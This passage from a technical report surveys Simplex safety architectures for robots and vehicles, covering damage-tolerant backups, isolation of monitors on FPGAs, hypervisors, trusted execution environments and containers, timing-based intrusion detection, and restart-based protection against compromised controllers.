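A backup that shares no software with the primary still controls the same machine, so a fault in that machine can disable both. Bansal and colleagues treat brake failure as outside the guarantee of a Simplex system because the safety software neither monitors nor controls the braking system. Engineers still have to deal with worn brakes, even though the proof doesn't cover them.

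Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, extend the architecture to some kinds of physical damage, including damage that occurs together with a software failure in the primary. They describe the machine by

ẋ = Ax + Bu + f.

Here x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change, u is the command, and A and B come from the model of the undamaged machine. The term f is everything the model leaves out. It is small in normal operation and grows when, for example, a damaged wheel adds friction.

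RSimplex adds an uncertainty monitor that estimates f by comparing the machine's actual movement with the movement the model predicts for the same command. It then filters out rapid changes in the result. Because the calculation includes the actual command, a faulty primary that sends absurd commands does not distort the estimate.

The system then has two rules for switching to the backup:

- Switch if the estimate of f is larger than an undamaged machine could produce.
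- Switch if the state is about to leave the region from which the backup can keep the machine safe.

The second is the usual Simplex rule. The first can detect damage while the machine is still well inside the region.

The backup is also different. In one version, its command is

u = Kx − σ̂,

where Kx is the command that would stabilise an undamaged machine and σ̂ is the uncertainty monitor's estimate. Subtracting the estimate cancels much of the damage's effect. Wang and colleagues prove that the damaged machine then stays within a fixed distance of the path an undamaged one would follow. They shrink the switching region by that distance, using the worst damage the design allows for. The guarantee therefore does not depend on detecting the damage quickly.

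RSimplex was tested in a simulation of an aircraft's pitching motion. In 5,000 runs with different starting states and failure times, the first rule detected the damage within 0.2 s in 99.9% of cases. That rule missed a disturbance that oscillated 150 times a second, because the filter removed most of it. The second rule would still detect such a failure, but later.

As intended, the first rule also did not trigger when the primary sent random commands, because the aircraft was undamaged. In a test that combined both faults, the primary began sending random commands at 0.25 s, and the second rule switched to the backup at 0.56 s. The backup then steadied the aircraft despite damage at 1 s and again at 2 s.

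These are simulations of a simple model, and the proof requires a known limit on f, a minimum time between failures, and fault-free software in everything except the primary. The proof also assumes that no sensor or actuator fails, so it doesn't cover the rover's most obvious problem, worn brakes. If the brakes can slow the rover by only 1.5 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², the backup can't compensate because it already brakes as hard as it can. The threshold has to increase from 2.04 m to 2.50 m. With the old threshold, the rover could hit the wall at about 1.2 m/s.

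If the brakes wear slowly, the test before each shift can measure their force, and the monitor can update the threshold. A sudden loss is harder to handle. If the brakes weaken when the rover is 2.2 m from the wall, the monitor could order the switch immediately and the rover could still hit the wall at about 0.9 m/s. The engineer therefore has to set the threshold at 2.50 m from the start if the braking force can drop that far without warning. (An attacker who weakens the brakes may also falsify the measurements that would reveal it, which requires other defences.)

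### When every design follows the same mistaken requirement

Suppose the rover's written requirements mention walls but not stairs. The primary drives towards a staircase. The monitor finds no wall within the threshold, so it leaves the primary in command. The rover falls down the stairs even though every component worked as specified. More backups from other teams would not have helped, because they would have followed the same requirements.

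A fault in the shared requirements has β = 1 in the earlier formula. If one dangerous failure in 20 comes from the requirements, diversity can prevent at most 95% of dangerous failures, however many versions the engineer adds. Verification does not help either, because it checks the backup against the same requirements.

The experiments on separately written programs provide little evidence about this problem. They check each program against a reference program based on the same specification, so they miss any hazard that the specification omits. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors they found to weaknesses in the specification, but the most common error was a geometry mistake in a difficult part of the specification. Ambiguous wording about angles explains a smaller group of errors. According to Shape of Code, people often blame the shared specification for common mistakes, but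 no known published study has tested this.

One of the UCLA experiments used three specifications in different notations, but according to Knight and Leveson, it did not test whether the failures were independent. Three specifications of the same intended behaviour could also all omit the same hazard.

A separately written standby unit might not have saved Ariane 501. A second team might have happened to store the velocity number in a larger format, but it would have worked from the same requirements, which omitted the new trajectory and required the unit to shut down after an error. Its unit could therefore have met the specification and failed too. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) treats the loss as a case study in system engineering, which is more useful than treating it as one unprotected line of code.

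Getting requirements from a different source is more likely to help than using a different programmer. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that people from outside the project review specifications as well as code, and that they examine whether the arguments are sound instead of checking that verification was done. An engineer can also add a safeguard that addresses a different hazard. For the rover, this could be a downward-facing sensor that triggers the brakes where the floor ends, specified by someone who has walked around the building.

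## Separating the monitor and backup from the primary controller's computer

The downward-facing sensor is useless if the monitor that reads it has stopped. When the rover's primary, backup and monitor all run on one computer, a single operating-system crash can stop all three. An engineer can prevent this by running the monitor and backup where the primary cannot disrupt them.

This separation, called isolation, must prevent a fault or an intruder in the primary controller from altering the monitor or the backup, or from delaying them beyond a known bound. Delay is easier to overlook because one program can slow another without touching its data.

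Every command to the actuators must also pass through the isolated side, so that the primary controller cannot keep driving after the monitor has triggered a stop.

### A separate chip for the monitor and backup

The strongest isolation uses separate hardware. In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) address the problem that a verified backup still depends on unverified layers beneath it: the operating system, the middleware that passes messages between programs, and the microprocessor. Their System-Level Simplex architecture leaves the primary on an ordinary processor and moves the monitor and backup to a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture.

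On the rover, the signals would take this path:

1. The distance and speed sensors send their readings to the FPGA and to the processor.
2. The processor runs the primary and sends its command to the FPGA.
3. The FPGA computes the backup's command and tests whether the rover is still far enough from the wall.
4. The FPGA sends one of the two commands to the brakes and motors, which have no other input.

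If the operating system crashes or the processor breaks, the primary's commands stop arriving or make no sense, and the FPGA uses the backup's commands instead. The backup needs no operating system, so nothing else competes with it for time to run.

Writing circuits by hand would introduce a new source of mistakes, so Bak and colleagues automated much of the work. Their tools build and check a description of the system in AADL, a language for the architecture of embedded systems, then generate the FPGA's circuits as code in VHDL, a hardware description language. In an industrial case study, *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture*, Bak (2009) used a model checker to help create and verify the monitor's decision logic before generating the VHDL. Generating the code from the verified design reduces the risk that the built circuit differs from that design, but it cannot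 reveal wrong assumptions about the machine, such as stronger brakes than it has.

Bak and colleagues applied the architecture to an inverted pendulum and a cardiac pacemaker. The pendulum system withstood the faults they injected into its software controller and operating system. They compared the pacemaker's safety guarantees with those of a previous-generation device.

If the primary's processor can load new circuits into the FPGA, a fault or an intruder on that processor could replace the monitor. *S3A*, which reuses this hardware split, assumes that only authorised engineers can access the trusted hardware, and suggests that the final product use an FPGA that nobody can rewrite. The engineer also has to check separately whether the two chips share a power supply.

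The main disadvantage is cost, because the machine needs an extra component and the team needs people who can design hardware. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) describes the architecture as challenging to use on most off-the-shelf multicore chips, and proposes a cheaper design that needs only one processor and recovers by restarting it.

### Borrowing a processor the machine already has

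Some machines contain two processors with spare capacity. *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance in Inherently Redundant Fail-Operational Systems* (Dörr, Sandmann and colleagues, 2020) uses each one as the other's fallback. Its example is a car with an electric motor in each front wheel and a microcontroller (a small computer on one chip) for each motor. If one microcontroller fails, the other keeps controlling its own motor and also runs a simplified controller for the other wheel.

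An FPGA sits between each microcontroller and its motor. It contains the switch but not the backup, and works as follows:

1. At a fixed interval, the FPGA sends the microcontroller a random 8-bit number. The microcontroller has to change the number in an agreed way and return it before a deadline.
2. If the answer is late or wrong, the FPGA stops passing on that microcontroller's commands.
3. The FPGA tells the other microcontroller to start the simplified controller and sends it the failed controller's last saved internal values.
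4. The FPGA resets the failed microcontroller and can return control to it if it recovers.

Three copies of this logic run in parallel and vote, so a random hardware fault in one copy does no harm. In the prototype, all three copies are on the same FPGA, so a loss of power to that chip would stop all three.

To test the design, Dörr and colleagues cut one microcontroller's power 300 times for each configuration. With a 4 ms control cycle, a challenge every millisecond and 256 bits of saved values, the FPGA detected the failure within 1.380 ms. Starting the fallback and transferring the values took at most another 3.187 ms, so the whole recovery took no more than 4.567 ms. The car could go without control for 50 to 100 ms before a hazard might arise.

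The communication link limited how many saved values the fallback could receive. The messages for a takeover took up to 3.3 ms of the 4 ms cycle. Twice as many saved values would have taken 5.6 ms, too long for the fallback to be ready within one cycle. The three copies of the logic used about 11% of the FPGA's basic logic elements, mostly for the communication controllers.

This prototype protects against a much narrower set of faults than System-Level Simplex, covering only the complete failure of one microcontroller at a time and excluding attacks. A microcontroller that answers every challenge correctly while steering the car into a wall would keep control, because the FPGA does not test whether the car's state is recoverable. An engineer who wants a Simplex system would have to add that test. The fallback should also check the saved values before using them, since they come from a controller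 that has just failed.

### Two operating systems on one chip

Separate processors add size, weight and power consumption, which small robots can't always accommodate. A hypervisor lets the primary controller share one chip with the monitor and backup. This software runs several operating systems and controls which memory, processor cores and devices each may use.

*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, first released in 2025. Its hypervisor, CLARE, runs directly on the hardware and divides the chip into two domains. The "rich" domain runs Linux and the primary controller, a neural network. The "safe" domain runs the monitor, the backup, and the software for safety-critical sensors and actuators.

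Each device belongs to one domain. On the team's test rover, the safe domain owns the Ethernet port for the lidar and the USB port for the motors. The rich domain owns a second USB port for the camera and a second Ethernet port for the wireless connection. Even if the primary's Linux crashes or an intruder takes it over, it cannot access the motors directly.

The domains exchange data through two areas of shared memory. The safe domain can write to one and only read the other, and the rich domain has the opposite permissions. The primary can therefore send a bad command, which the monitor is designed to handle, but it cannot overwrite the sensor readings the monitor uses.

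The first test machine was a Furuta pendulum, a pole balanced on the end of a rotating arm. The safe domain ran a real-time operating system on one of the chip's four cores, and the rich domain used the other three. The monitor ran every 2 ms and the controllers every 4 ms. The monitor switched to the backup if the pendulum left an ellipsoid of recoverable states, or if the primary's latest command had not arrived on time.

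In 10,000 measurements, sending the state to the neural network and receiving its command took between 0.289 and 3.976 ms. The longest time was 24 microseconds short of the 4 ms period, and 10,000 periods cover only 40 seconds of operation, so some commands would probably be late in a longer run. This is mainly a performance problem, because a late command makes the monitor switch to the backup, which doesn't depend on Linux. The monitor's own calculation and decision took less than 4 microseconds.

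The pendulum's switching rule has a more serious gap. It tests only the current state, so a bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable set before the monitor acts. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, and they left out a prediction of the next state because time and computing resources were tight and their ellipsoid was conservative. They never saw the problem in their experiments. Still, the safety proof requires a margin for the reaction time, and isolating the monitor does not add that margin to its threshold.

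The second machine was a rover that drove along a 20-metre corridor course. Its monitor used only lidar distances. It limited the speed to 1.5 m/s and then 1 m/s as the rover approached an obstacle, and finally ordered a stop that a person had to acknowledge. The experiments gave these results:

- A 64-byte message travelled to the other domain and back in 10 microseconds or less in more than 99% of 10,000 measurements.
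- When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within the lidar's 100 ms period.
- When the researchers doubled the neural network's speed commands to imitate an attack, the monitor limited the speed and the rover completed the course without a safety stop.

For the rover in this report's example, 10 microseconds of delay adds about 0.04 mm of travel, so communication between domains is not the problem. The imitation attack tested the monitor's response to bad commands. It provides little evidence about the hypervisor, because the researchers changed the speed through an input they had built for the purpose, and nobody tried to cross from one domain into the other. The researchers say it might not count as a proper cyber-attack.

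The rover's safe domain also ran Linux, in a reduced version without internet access, and the Robot Operating System. The team chose them for their ready-made sensor and motor software. This copy of Linux is isolated from the primary's crashes, but it can still make the backup late, as happened in the SOTER drone tests. The rover met its 100 ms deadline in all 3,000 measured cycles, about five minutes of driving.

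The hypervisor itself needs no extra chip, but it uses up other resources. The rover's safe domain needed two of the four cores. Every sensor needed a port that one domain could own, which complicated design and debugging, and the link between the two copies of the Robot Operating System took several attempts to get working. The chip, its clock, its power supply and the hypervisor also remain possible sources of common-cause faults. (Three members of the team have ties to Accelerat, the company behind CLARE: two sit on its board and hold a financial interest, and one is an employee.)

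### How a program can slow down a neighbour it cannot touch

Suppose a hypervisor gives the rover's backup one core and the primary another, and neither can read or write the other's data. The cores still get their data through the same hardware:

1. The backup requests a number. The chip's cache, a small, fast memory, holds a copy and supplies it in perhaps 10 nanoseconds.
2. The primary processes a large camera image. If both cores use the same cache, the image displaces the backup's numbers.
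3. The backup requests the same number again. This time it has to come from main memory, which takes perhaps 100 nanoseconds.
4. The primary has already sent main memory many requests, so the backup's request has to wait behind them.

Memory protection does not prevent any of this, because each program uses only its own data. A primary with many images to process can cause these problems without being malicious.

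The rover's backup, monitor and device drivers together use 62% of one core when nothing slows them down, and the backup finishes 25 ms after it becomes ready. If every task took 1.6 times as long, the backup would finish 49.6 ms after becoming ready, just before its next run was due. That delay alone would add about 9 cm to the switching threshold. If every task took twice as long, the tasks would need 124% of the core's time, and the backup would fall further behind every cycle until the slowdown ended.

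*Verifiable COTS-based cyber-physical systems* (Bak, 2013) identifies this interference as the main problem with using off-the-shelf components in real-time systems. It can come from other cores or from peripherals, such as a network card that writes directly to memory. A verified operating system does not remove it. *Side-Channel Attack Resistance*, SoS-VO's summary of a research project led by Heechul Yun, warns that attacks on shared hardware can disrupt the timing of critical functions even if the software is formally verified.

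In *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2018) ran a memory-intensive program on one core of a flying quadcopter's four-core computer. The program could not access the flight controller's data or use its cores, but the drone began to drift and soon crashed.

They then repeated the flight with MemGuard, an addition to Linux that limits how many memory accesses each core can make in each short period. Hardware counters track the accesses, and a core that reaches its limit has to wait for the next period. With MemGuard on, the drone wobbled briefly and then steadied. The published results show one flight with MemGuard and one without, so they demonstrate the danger convincingly but don't establish how reliable the protection is.

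A budget lets the engineer calculate a limit on the delay. Suppose main memory handles one request every 100 nanoseconds, and the primary's core may make 2,000 requests per millisecond. The primary can then occupy the memory for at most 0.2 ms of every millisecond. The backup gets at least the other 0.8 ms, so it takes at most 25% longer, well below the 60% at which the rover's schedule becomes full. However, the primary runs more slowly whenever it reaches its budget.

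This calculation assumes that the primary cannot push the backup's data out of the cache. Cache partitioning ensures this by reserving part of the cache for each side, which leaves both with less cache. The calculation also assumes that nothing else uses the memory. MemGuard counts only accesses by processor cores, so a camera or network card that writes directly to memory needs a separate limit.

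CLARE offers both cache partitioning and memory-bandwidth reservation. But Nesti and colleagues report no test in which the rich domain used memory heavily, and their neural networks were very small (the one for the pendulum had only 769 parameters). A large vision network would compete for memory far more, so the short delays they measured may not apply to a robot that uses one. An assessor should ask for the backup's longest response time while every other core and device is using memory as heavily as its budget allows.

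### A protected region inside the processor

Many processors, including inexpensive ones, have a trusted execution environment, a region whose code and data the main operating system cannot read or alter. The best-known version, Arm's TrustZone, divides a processor's work between a secure state and a non-secure state. Software in the secure state controls which memory and peripherals the non-secure software may use.

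*CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025), a design for protecting controllers from tampering, puts only a few small programs in the secure state. It leaves the main controller outside because a large program there would be harder to verify and give an attacker more to exploit. The secure programs store the sensor inputs and the controller's settings, check each command, and start a recovery procedure if a check fails.

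One check is whether the command arrived on time. The other compares the controlled quantity with the value it should be approaching, called the setpoint. In a healthy system of the kind they consider, it should stay within

setpoint ± e^(−ωξt),

where t is the time since the manoeuvre began, and ω and ξ describe how quickly the system settles. The permitted range starts wide and narrows as the system should be getting closer to the setpoint. An engineer can calculate both constants in advance, so the check needs very little computation.

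Longari and colleagues applied this to anti-lock brakes, which have a control period of 5 ms. On a real microcontroller, the check and the transitions between states took 502 microseconds, or 10% of the period. Looking up the exponential in a table reduced this to 27 microseconds, or about 0.5%.

The evidence that CyFence detects tampering comes from simulation. Detection took between 0.18 and 0.88 s, depending on how much the tampering changed the controller. In the most harmful braking test, a car slowing from 35 to 5 m/s needed 62.87 m without tampering, 90.68 m with tampering, and 63.87 m with tampering and CyFence. The tampering that took longest to detect added less than a metre to the braking distance, even without CyFence.

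However, CyFence can't replace a Simplex monitor, because its limits describe how a healthy controller behaves, not the recoverable set. An extra 0.88 s of detection delay would raise the example rover's threshold from 2.04 m to 5.7 m. CyFence's formula also ignores model errors and sensor noise, so the permitted range eventually becomes narrower than the noise. In the braking test, the recovery procedure switched to an unmodified copy of the same controller, which protects against tampering but not design mistakes. Longari and colleagues also assume that sensor network data is trustworthy.

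### Protected code still needs time to run

A trusted execution environment can prevent the backup from being read or altered without guaranteeing that it runs. On a small microcontroller with TrustZone, the secure and non-secure states take turns on the same core. If the monitor runs only when non-secure software calls it, a crashed or hostile primary can keep it from running by never making the call. A deadline check that depends on the same call won't run either.

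*Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) examines a closely related conflict. A device has to prove to a remote computer that it ran a particular program correctly, such as one that reads a sensor. Earlier methods protected the program by forbidding all interruptions until it finished, which could delay an urgent task such as braking.

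The PEARTS system allows a program to be interrupted. PEARTS runs beside FreeRTOS, a common real-time operating system that often gives all its tasks the same privileges, so one task can interfere with another. PEARTS uses TrustZone to protect the paused program's code, data and peripherals, and to ensure that the program resumes at the correct instruction.

The untrusted operating system still controls when the program resumes, so it can delay the program. PEARTS therefore records where each interruption occurred and how long it lasted, and the remote computer checks whether the delay was acceptable. This is enough for judging a sensor reading afterwards, but it can't stop a rover from hitting a wall if the backup runs too late.

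An engineer can avoid this with TrustZone by assigning a timer to the secure state and giving its interrupts priority over all non-secure ones. The timer then starts the monitor at fixed intervals, whatever the primary is doing. The secure state must also control the connection to the brakes, or the primary could override the backup as soon as it resumed running on the core. The secure programs have to be short, because everything else on the core waits while they run.

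An assessor can check this by asking what starts the monitor. If a call from the main operating system starts it, the design protects the monitor's code but does not guarantee that the monitor will run.

### Containers as an early low-cost alternative

ContainerDrone, the system in Chen and colleagues' memory experiment, used containers, the cheapest form of separation. A container is a group of programs that the operating system gives a restricted view of the computer and a limited share of its resources. All containers on a computer share the same kernel, the core of the operating system.

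The primary ran in a container on one of the four cores of a Raspberry Pi 3, an inexpensive hobbyist computer. The monitor and backup ran outside the container. The container had no access to the sensors or motors, so software on the host sent it sensor data and received its motor commands over an internal network connection. The container could not raise its programs' priority, and the host limited how many network messages it could send.

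The monitor switched to the backup if the primary's commands stopped arriving or the drone's orientation error became too large. In one test, the researchers shut down the primary in flight, and the monitor detected the missing commands and switched. In another, a program in the container flooded the monitor's side with messages. Despite the message limit, the drone flew in widening circles until its orientation error triggered the backup, which steadied it.

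The container used almost no processing power. The cores were idle 95 to 99% of the time with it running, within one percentage point of the figures without it. With a virtual machine, they were idle 77 to 86% of the time. That comparison exaggerates the overhead of a hypervisor, because the virtual machine emulated an older type of processor in software, which is much slower than dividing up the real one.

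Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot escape from the container and that the host operating system is verified. Their prototype ran on ordinary Linux because no autopilot hardware worked with a verified system. A kernel crash there would stop the primary, the monitor and the backup together. System-Level Simplex had been designed nine years earlier to survive that fault. The memory experiment is still valuable, but a container is a weak basis for a safety case.

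### Choosing a method

The choice between a hypervisor and separate hardware depends mainly on which failures the backup must survive. The example rover can stop by braking, so a hypervisor may be enough if a separate hardware timer applies the brakes when the safe domain stops responding. A drone would fall if the shared chip failed, which is a strong reason to give its backup separate hardware.

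Engineers can also combine methods by using chips that contain both processor cores and an FPGA, such as those in the Sant'Anna experiments. If the monitor and backup ran in the FPGA, they would not depend on the operating system, and no extra chip would be needed. They would still share the chip's power supply with the primary controller.

The table assumes that the isolated side controls the actuators and that the engineer has checked the power supply separately.

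| Method | If the primary's operating system crashes | If the primary's processor chip fails | If the primary overloads the memory | Main cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate FPGA | The backup keeps working | The backup keeps working | No delay if the FPGA uses its own memory | An extra chip and hardware design skills | Machines that must keep operating after a chip failure |
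| Hypervisor | The backup keeps working | The backup may fail too | A limited delay, if the engineer partitions the cache and limits memory use | Processor cores, device ports and difficult set-up | Robots with a large learned primary and a simple way to stop |
| Trusted execution environment | The backup works if a secure timer starts it | The backup may fail too | Depends on the chip; several cores may need memory limits | Little running time, but the protected programs must be small | Low-cost machines with a very simple monitor and backup |
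| Container | The backup stops too | The backup stops too | A limited delay only with a tool such as MemGuard | Almost no processing power | Prototypes and tests where a crash is acceptable |

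## Keeping the machine safe when its control software is compromised

A separate chip or a hypervisor stops a faulty primary from disturbing the monitor and the backup. Unlike an accidental fault, an intruder who has taken over the primary's software can search for weaknesses in that separation.

The safety proof holds even if the primary controller is hostile, but not once an intruder can change the monitor, the backup or the switch. Engineers can check the software for signs of an intrusion. They can also assume that one has already happened, and restore clean software before the intruder has time to cause an accident.

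### What changes when a fault is deliberate

Designs for accidental faults rely on assumptions that an intruder can break on purpose. The single-processor restart design by Abdi and colleagues, described earlier, assumes that a fault can silence the backup or the monitor but never change their logic or output. It also assumes a minimum time between faults. Both assumptions are reasonable for crashes, but an intruder could reduce the monitor's stored threshold or attack again as soon as the machine recovered.

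An intruder can also choose when to crash the rover's monitor. A random crash will probably happen when the rover is nowhere near a wall, but an intruder can wait until the rover is driving toward one.

An attacker can cause combinations of faults that would almost never occur by chance. The earlier formula for double failures used β, the fraction of primary failures that also disable the backup. An intruder who finds a weakness shared by both controllers can disable them together every time, so a low β measured from accidental failures doesn't show that the backup would survive an attack. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) makes the same objection to designs that rely on redundant controllers.

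Finally, an intruder can hide what is happening. A man used radio commands to attack sewage pumping stations in Maroochy, Australia, whose equipment he had helped install. According to *S3A*, the incidents at first looked like unintentional faults, partly because the alarms did not reach the central computer. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, replaced code in industrial controllers and ran motors outside their normal speed range while operators saw readings that looked normal.

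The 2017 intrusion known as Triton targeted a refinery's safety system itself, which was made by Schneider Electric. The malware was meant to stop the system from protecting the refinery while it appeared to work normally, according to the US Department of Justice, which in 2022 announced charges against an employee of a Russian military research institute. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice.

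The refinery's safety system had the same role as a Simplex monitor and backup. It shut the plant down because the intruders' software caused a fault, which more careful intruders might have avoided. An assessor should therefore ask who can change the monitor's program, over which connection, and whether that connection is physically open while the machine runs.

### Checking how long the control program takes

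The Secure System Simplex Architecture (S3A), published in 2013, looks for intrusions by timing the primary controller. Programs that control machines usually repeat the same short calculation, so their running time barely varies. Any code an intruder adds takes extra time to run.

*S3A* adds this timing check to the FPGA that runs the monitor and backup in System-Level Simplex. The researchers tested it on an inverted pendulum. The primary ran 50 times a second on an ordinary four-core computer with Linux, and the check worked as follows:

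1. The control program sends the FPGA a message when it starts each calculation and another when it finishes.
2. The idle task, which runs when the processor has nothing else to do, also sends regular messages. Without these, an intruder could leave the control program alone and work in the gaps between its calculations.
3. The FPGA measures the time between messages and compares it with a permitted minimum and maximum.
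4. If a message arrives too early or too late, the FPGA switches to the backup. It also switches if the pendulum's physical state fails the usual Simplex test.

To set the limits, the researchers ran the control program 100,000 times. After the first few runs, nearly all the run times were within 0.6 microseconds of each other. The FPGA also had to allow for variation in message delivery, so it accepted times from 4.6 to 5.7 microseconds.

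S3A takes up to 5.7 microseconds to detect an intrusion, because the FPGA has to wait until the permitted time has passed. The paper's abstract gives the detection time as "within 0.6 µs", but that figure is the smallest change in running time S3A is meant to catch. It is slightly optimistic even for that, because a calculation that normally took 4.8 microseconds could take 0.9 microseconds longer and still finish within the limit.

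Each message took about 0.05 microseconds of processor time, which is negligible in a 20-millisecond control period. The larger burdens are the extra chip and the work of setting the timing limits, which the researchers did by hand.

To imitate malicious code, they added a short loop of arithmetic to the control program. Even a single pass through the loop moved the running time outside the normal range. They also tested the physical check alone, by taking over the primary and commanding the voltage that would topple the pendulum fastest. The monitor detected this after five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds. (The paper's table of results lists 10 milliseconds, but five cycles at 50 per second take 100.)

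The timing check was more than 10,000 times faster than the physical check, but an engineer could not use this speed to move the rover's threshold closer to the wall, because an intruder might evade the timing check and leave only the physical one.

The timing check is more useful against damage that the physical check does not cover. If the monitor had no limit set for a motor's speed, it would have allowed the kind of damage Stuxnet caused. A timing check might still have detected that unfamiliar code was running.

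### What a timing check can miss

Some changes don't affect the control program's timing. If an intruder changes the rover's target speed in memory from 1 m/s to 2 m/s, the program does the same calculation with a different number, and only the physical check can prevent an accident.

An intruder might also imitate the messages, because they come from the processor that S3A is checking. The S3A paper acknowledges this and suggests letting the FPGA read the processor's instruction count directly.

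False alarms are a more common problem. The researchers turned off interrupts while the control program ran, and shut down a neighbouring core that shared its cache. A few calculations still took much longer than the rest because other devices were using the same connection to the FPGA. If one calculation in 100,000 ran late, a controller running 50 times a second would switch to its backup unnecessarily about 43 times a day.

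The timing of many modern primaries varies far more. In the Sant'Anna pendulum experiments, the neural network's response time varied by nearly 4 milliseconds. A limit wide enough for that variation would be over 3,000 times wider than S3A's and would give an intruder plenty of time to act undetected. S3A is best suited to a simple control program on a processor that does little else.

SecureCore, another 2013 design, copes better with variation in timing. It learns a statistical profile of how long each block of the program takes. Yoon (2017), in *Secure and Dependable Cyber-Physical System Architectures*, describes it as using one core of a chip to monitor another, with a hardware module that collects the timing data.

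A profile can reveal changes that checking only the minimum and maximum would miss. Suppose a block takes 10 microseconds when the rover drives straight and 20 when it turns. A time of 15 microseconds is within those limits but should never occur in normal operation.

SecureCore needs no extra chip, but it uses up a core. Yoon notes that ordinary effects, such as one task interrupting another, can change a program's timing, so SecureCore could raise a false alarm in a situation missing from its training data. Yoon also used training data to build profiles of memory use and of requests to the operating system. Monitoring these along with timing makes evasion harder, because an intruder would have to imitate every signal, but none of these checks can guarantee detection.

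### Restarting before an intruder can cause an accident

Restart-based protection works without detecting an intrusion. It calculates how long the machine would remain recoverable if an intruder took full control as soon as the primary started, and restarts the computer from a clean copy of its software before that time runs out. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of resilience in machines under computer control, notes that an intruder can hide in a controller's memory indefinitely, which is a good reason to clear that memory regularly.

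Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, set out the cycle:

1. A small timer, separate from the main processor, triggers a restart.
2. The processor loads its software from memory that nobody can change while the machine is running.
3. The network and debugging connections stay closed. The backup controls the machine while another program calculates a safe time for the next restart.
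4. The processor sends that time to the timer, which accepts one setting and ignores any others until the next restart.
5. The connections open and the primary takes over.

The timer is the root of trust. An intruder who gains control in step 5 can stop every program on the processor but cannot cancel the restart. In the prototype, the timer was a cheap microcontroller wired to the main board's reset pin.

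If the machine is already too close to danger, no restart time is safe. The backup then stays in control, with the connections closed, and moves the machine away from danger until the calculation finds a safe restart time.

Unlike in an ordinary Simplex system, no monitor checks the primary while it is running. The restart replaces that check, so the monitor and backup can share a processor with software that an intruder may control.

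### The three conditions for a safe restart

Let x be the machine's current state, δ the time until the next restart and r the time the restart takes. During the restart, the actuators keep carrying out the last command they received, which may be the intruder's. The machine therefore has to stay safe under hostile control for δ + r, starting from x.

Let X be the set of states the machine could be in after exactly δ + r of hostile control. S is the safe set, and R is the part of the recoverable set that the engineer has been able to prove. The backup gets a fixed time, α, to bring the machine back into R. A restart after δ is safe if:

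1. Reach≤(x, δ + r, hostile) ⊆ S
2. Reach≤(X, α, backup) ⊆ S
3. Reach₌(X, α, backup) ⊆ R

Reach≤ means all the states the machine could pass through within the given time, and Reach₌ means the states it could be in at the end of that time. The first condition requires the machine to stay safe until the restart is complete, even if an intruder uses the actuators in the worst possible way. The second requires the machine to stay safe while the backup recovers it. The third requires the backup to bring the machine into R by the end of the recovery period, and from there the backup can keep it safe indefinitely.

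The program tries a value for δ, then increases it if the conditions hold and reduces it if they don't. It stops after a fixed computing time and subtracts that time from the result, because the machine keeps moving during the computation.

The earlier threshold formula can do the same for the rover. At 2 m/s and 5 m from the wall, with the usual sensor errors, a crash becomes unavoidable after 0.98 s of hostile acceleration. If a restart takes 0.39 s, and reading the sensors, computing and applying the brakes take the usual 0.25 s, the primary has 0.34 s to run.

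Within 3.53 m of the wall at that speed, the primary could not run at all, whereas a monitor on isolated hardware could leave it in command until the rover was 2.04 m away. The restart calculation allows the primary much more time once the backup has stopped the rover. From a standstill 2 m from the wall, a hostile primary would need 1.49 s to make a crash unavoidable, so the real primary could run for 0.85 s.

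### What the restarts cost

Abdi and colleagues tried the method on a small laboratory helicopter and a simulated warehouse. The helicopter was mounted on a stand, and its fans had to avoid hitting the surface below. The warehouse's temperature had to stay between 20 and 30 °C.

In a later journal article, Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Preserving Physical Safety Under Cyber Attacks*, added a version that runs the backup and the safety calculation in a trusted execution environment, so the computer does not have to restart each time. Abdi Taghi Abad (2019), in *Safety and Security of Cyber-Physical Systems*, compares the two versions in detail. Availability in this table means the share of time for which the primary is running:

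| | Helicopter | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Longest safe time | 1.23 s | 6,235 s (about 1 hour 44 minutes) |
| Availability with restarts, giving more weight to common states | 64.3% | 99.9% |
| Availability with restarts, counting all usable states equally | 51.2% | 99.9% |
| Availability with a trusted execution environment, counting all usable states equally | 85.1% | 99.9% |

The helicopter's primary loses between a third and half of its time to restarts, while the warehouse loses almost nothing. Availability in one cycle is

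δ/(δ + s + r),

where s is the time for which the connections stay closed. With a restart of 0.39 s and a closed period of 0.05 s, a machine that can safely run its primary for 1 s has an availability of 69%. If it can run the primary for only 0.2 s, availability falls to 31%. A machine that can run it for 6,000 s has an availability of 99.8% even if each restart takes 10 s.

The overhead is therefore greater for fast and unstable machines. A helicopter can hit the ground within a second or so, and its motors may be too weak to stop a fall that has already begun. A warehouse, by contrast, warms slowly even with every heater at full power.

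Short cycles cause practical problems too. A controller might need more than 1.23 s just to connect to a remote server and prove its identity. Each restart also erases the controller's memory, so the method suits only controllers that can work from current readings alone.

Using the trusted execution environment cut the switching time from 390 milliseconds to less than 12 microseconds. The helicopter's primary controller could then operate in a region 234% larger than before. Availability stayed below 100% because calculating the next safe time still took a while, especially near the edge of the safe set.

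The disadvantage is that an intruder stays in the main operating system until that system is restarted. The prototype had a 1 in 1,000 chance of restarting in each cycle, so with the warehouse's longest cycles, an intruder could stay for an average of 72 days. The warehouse would stay at a safe temperature, but the intruder could disrupt everything else. An engineer should therefore set the restart rate by elapsed time rather than by the number of cycles.

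### Tests with imitation attacks

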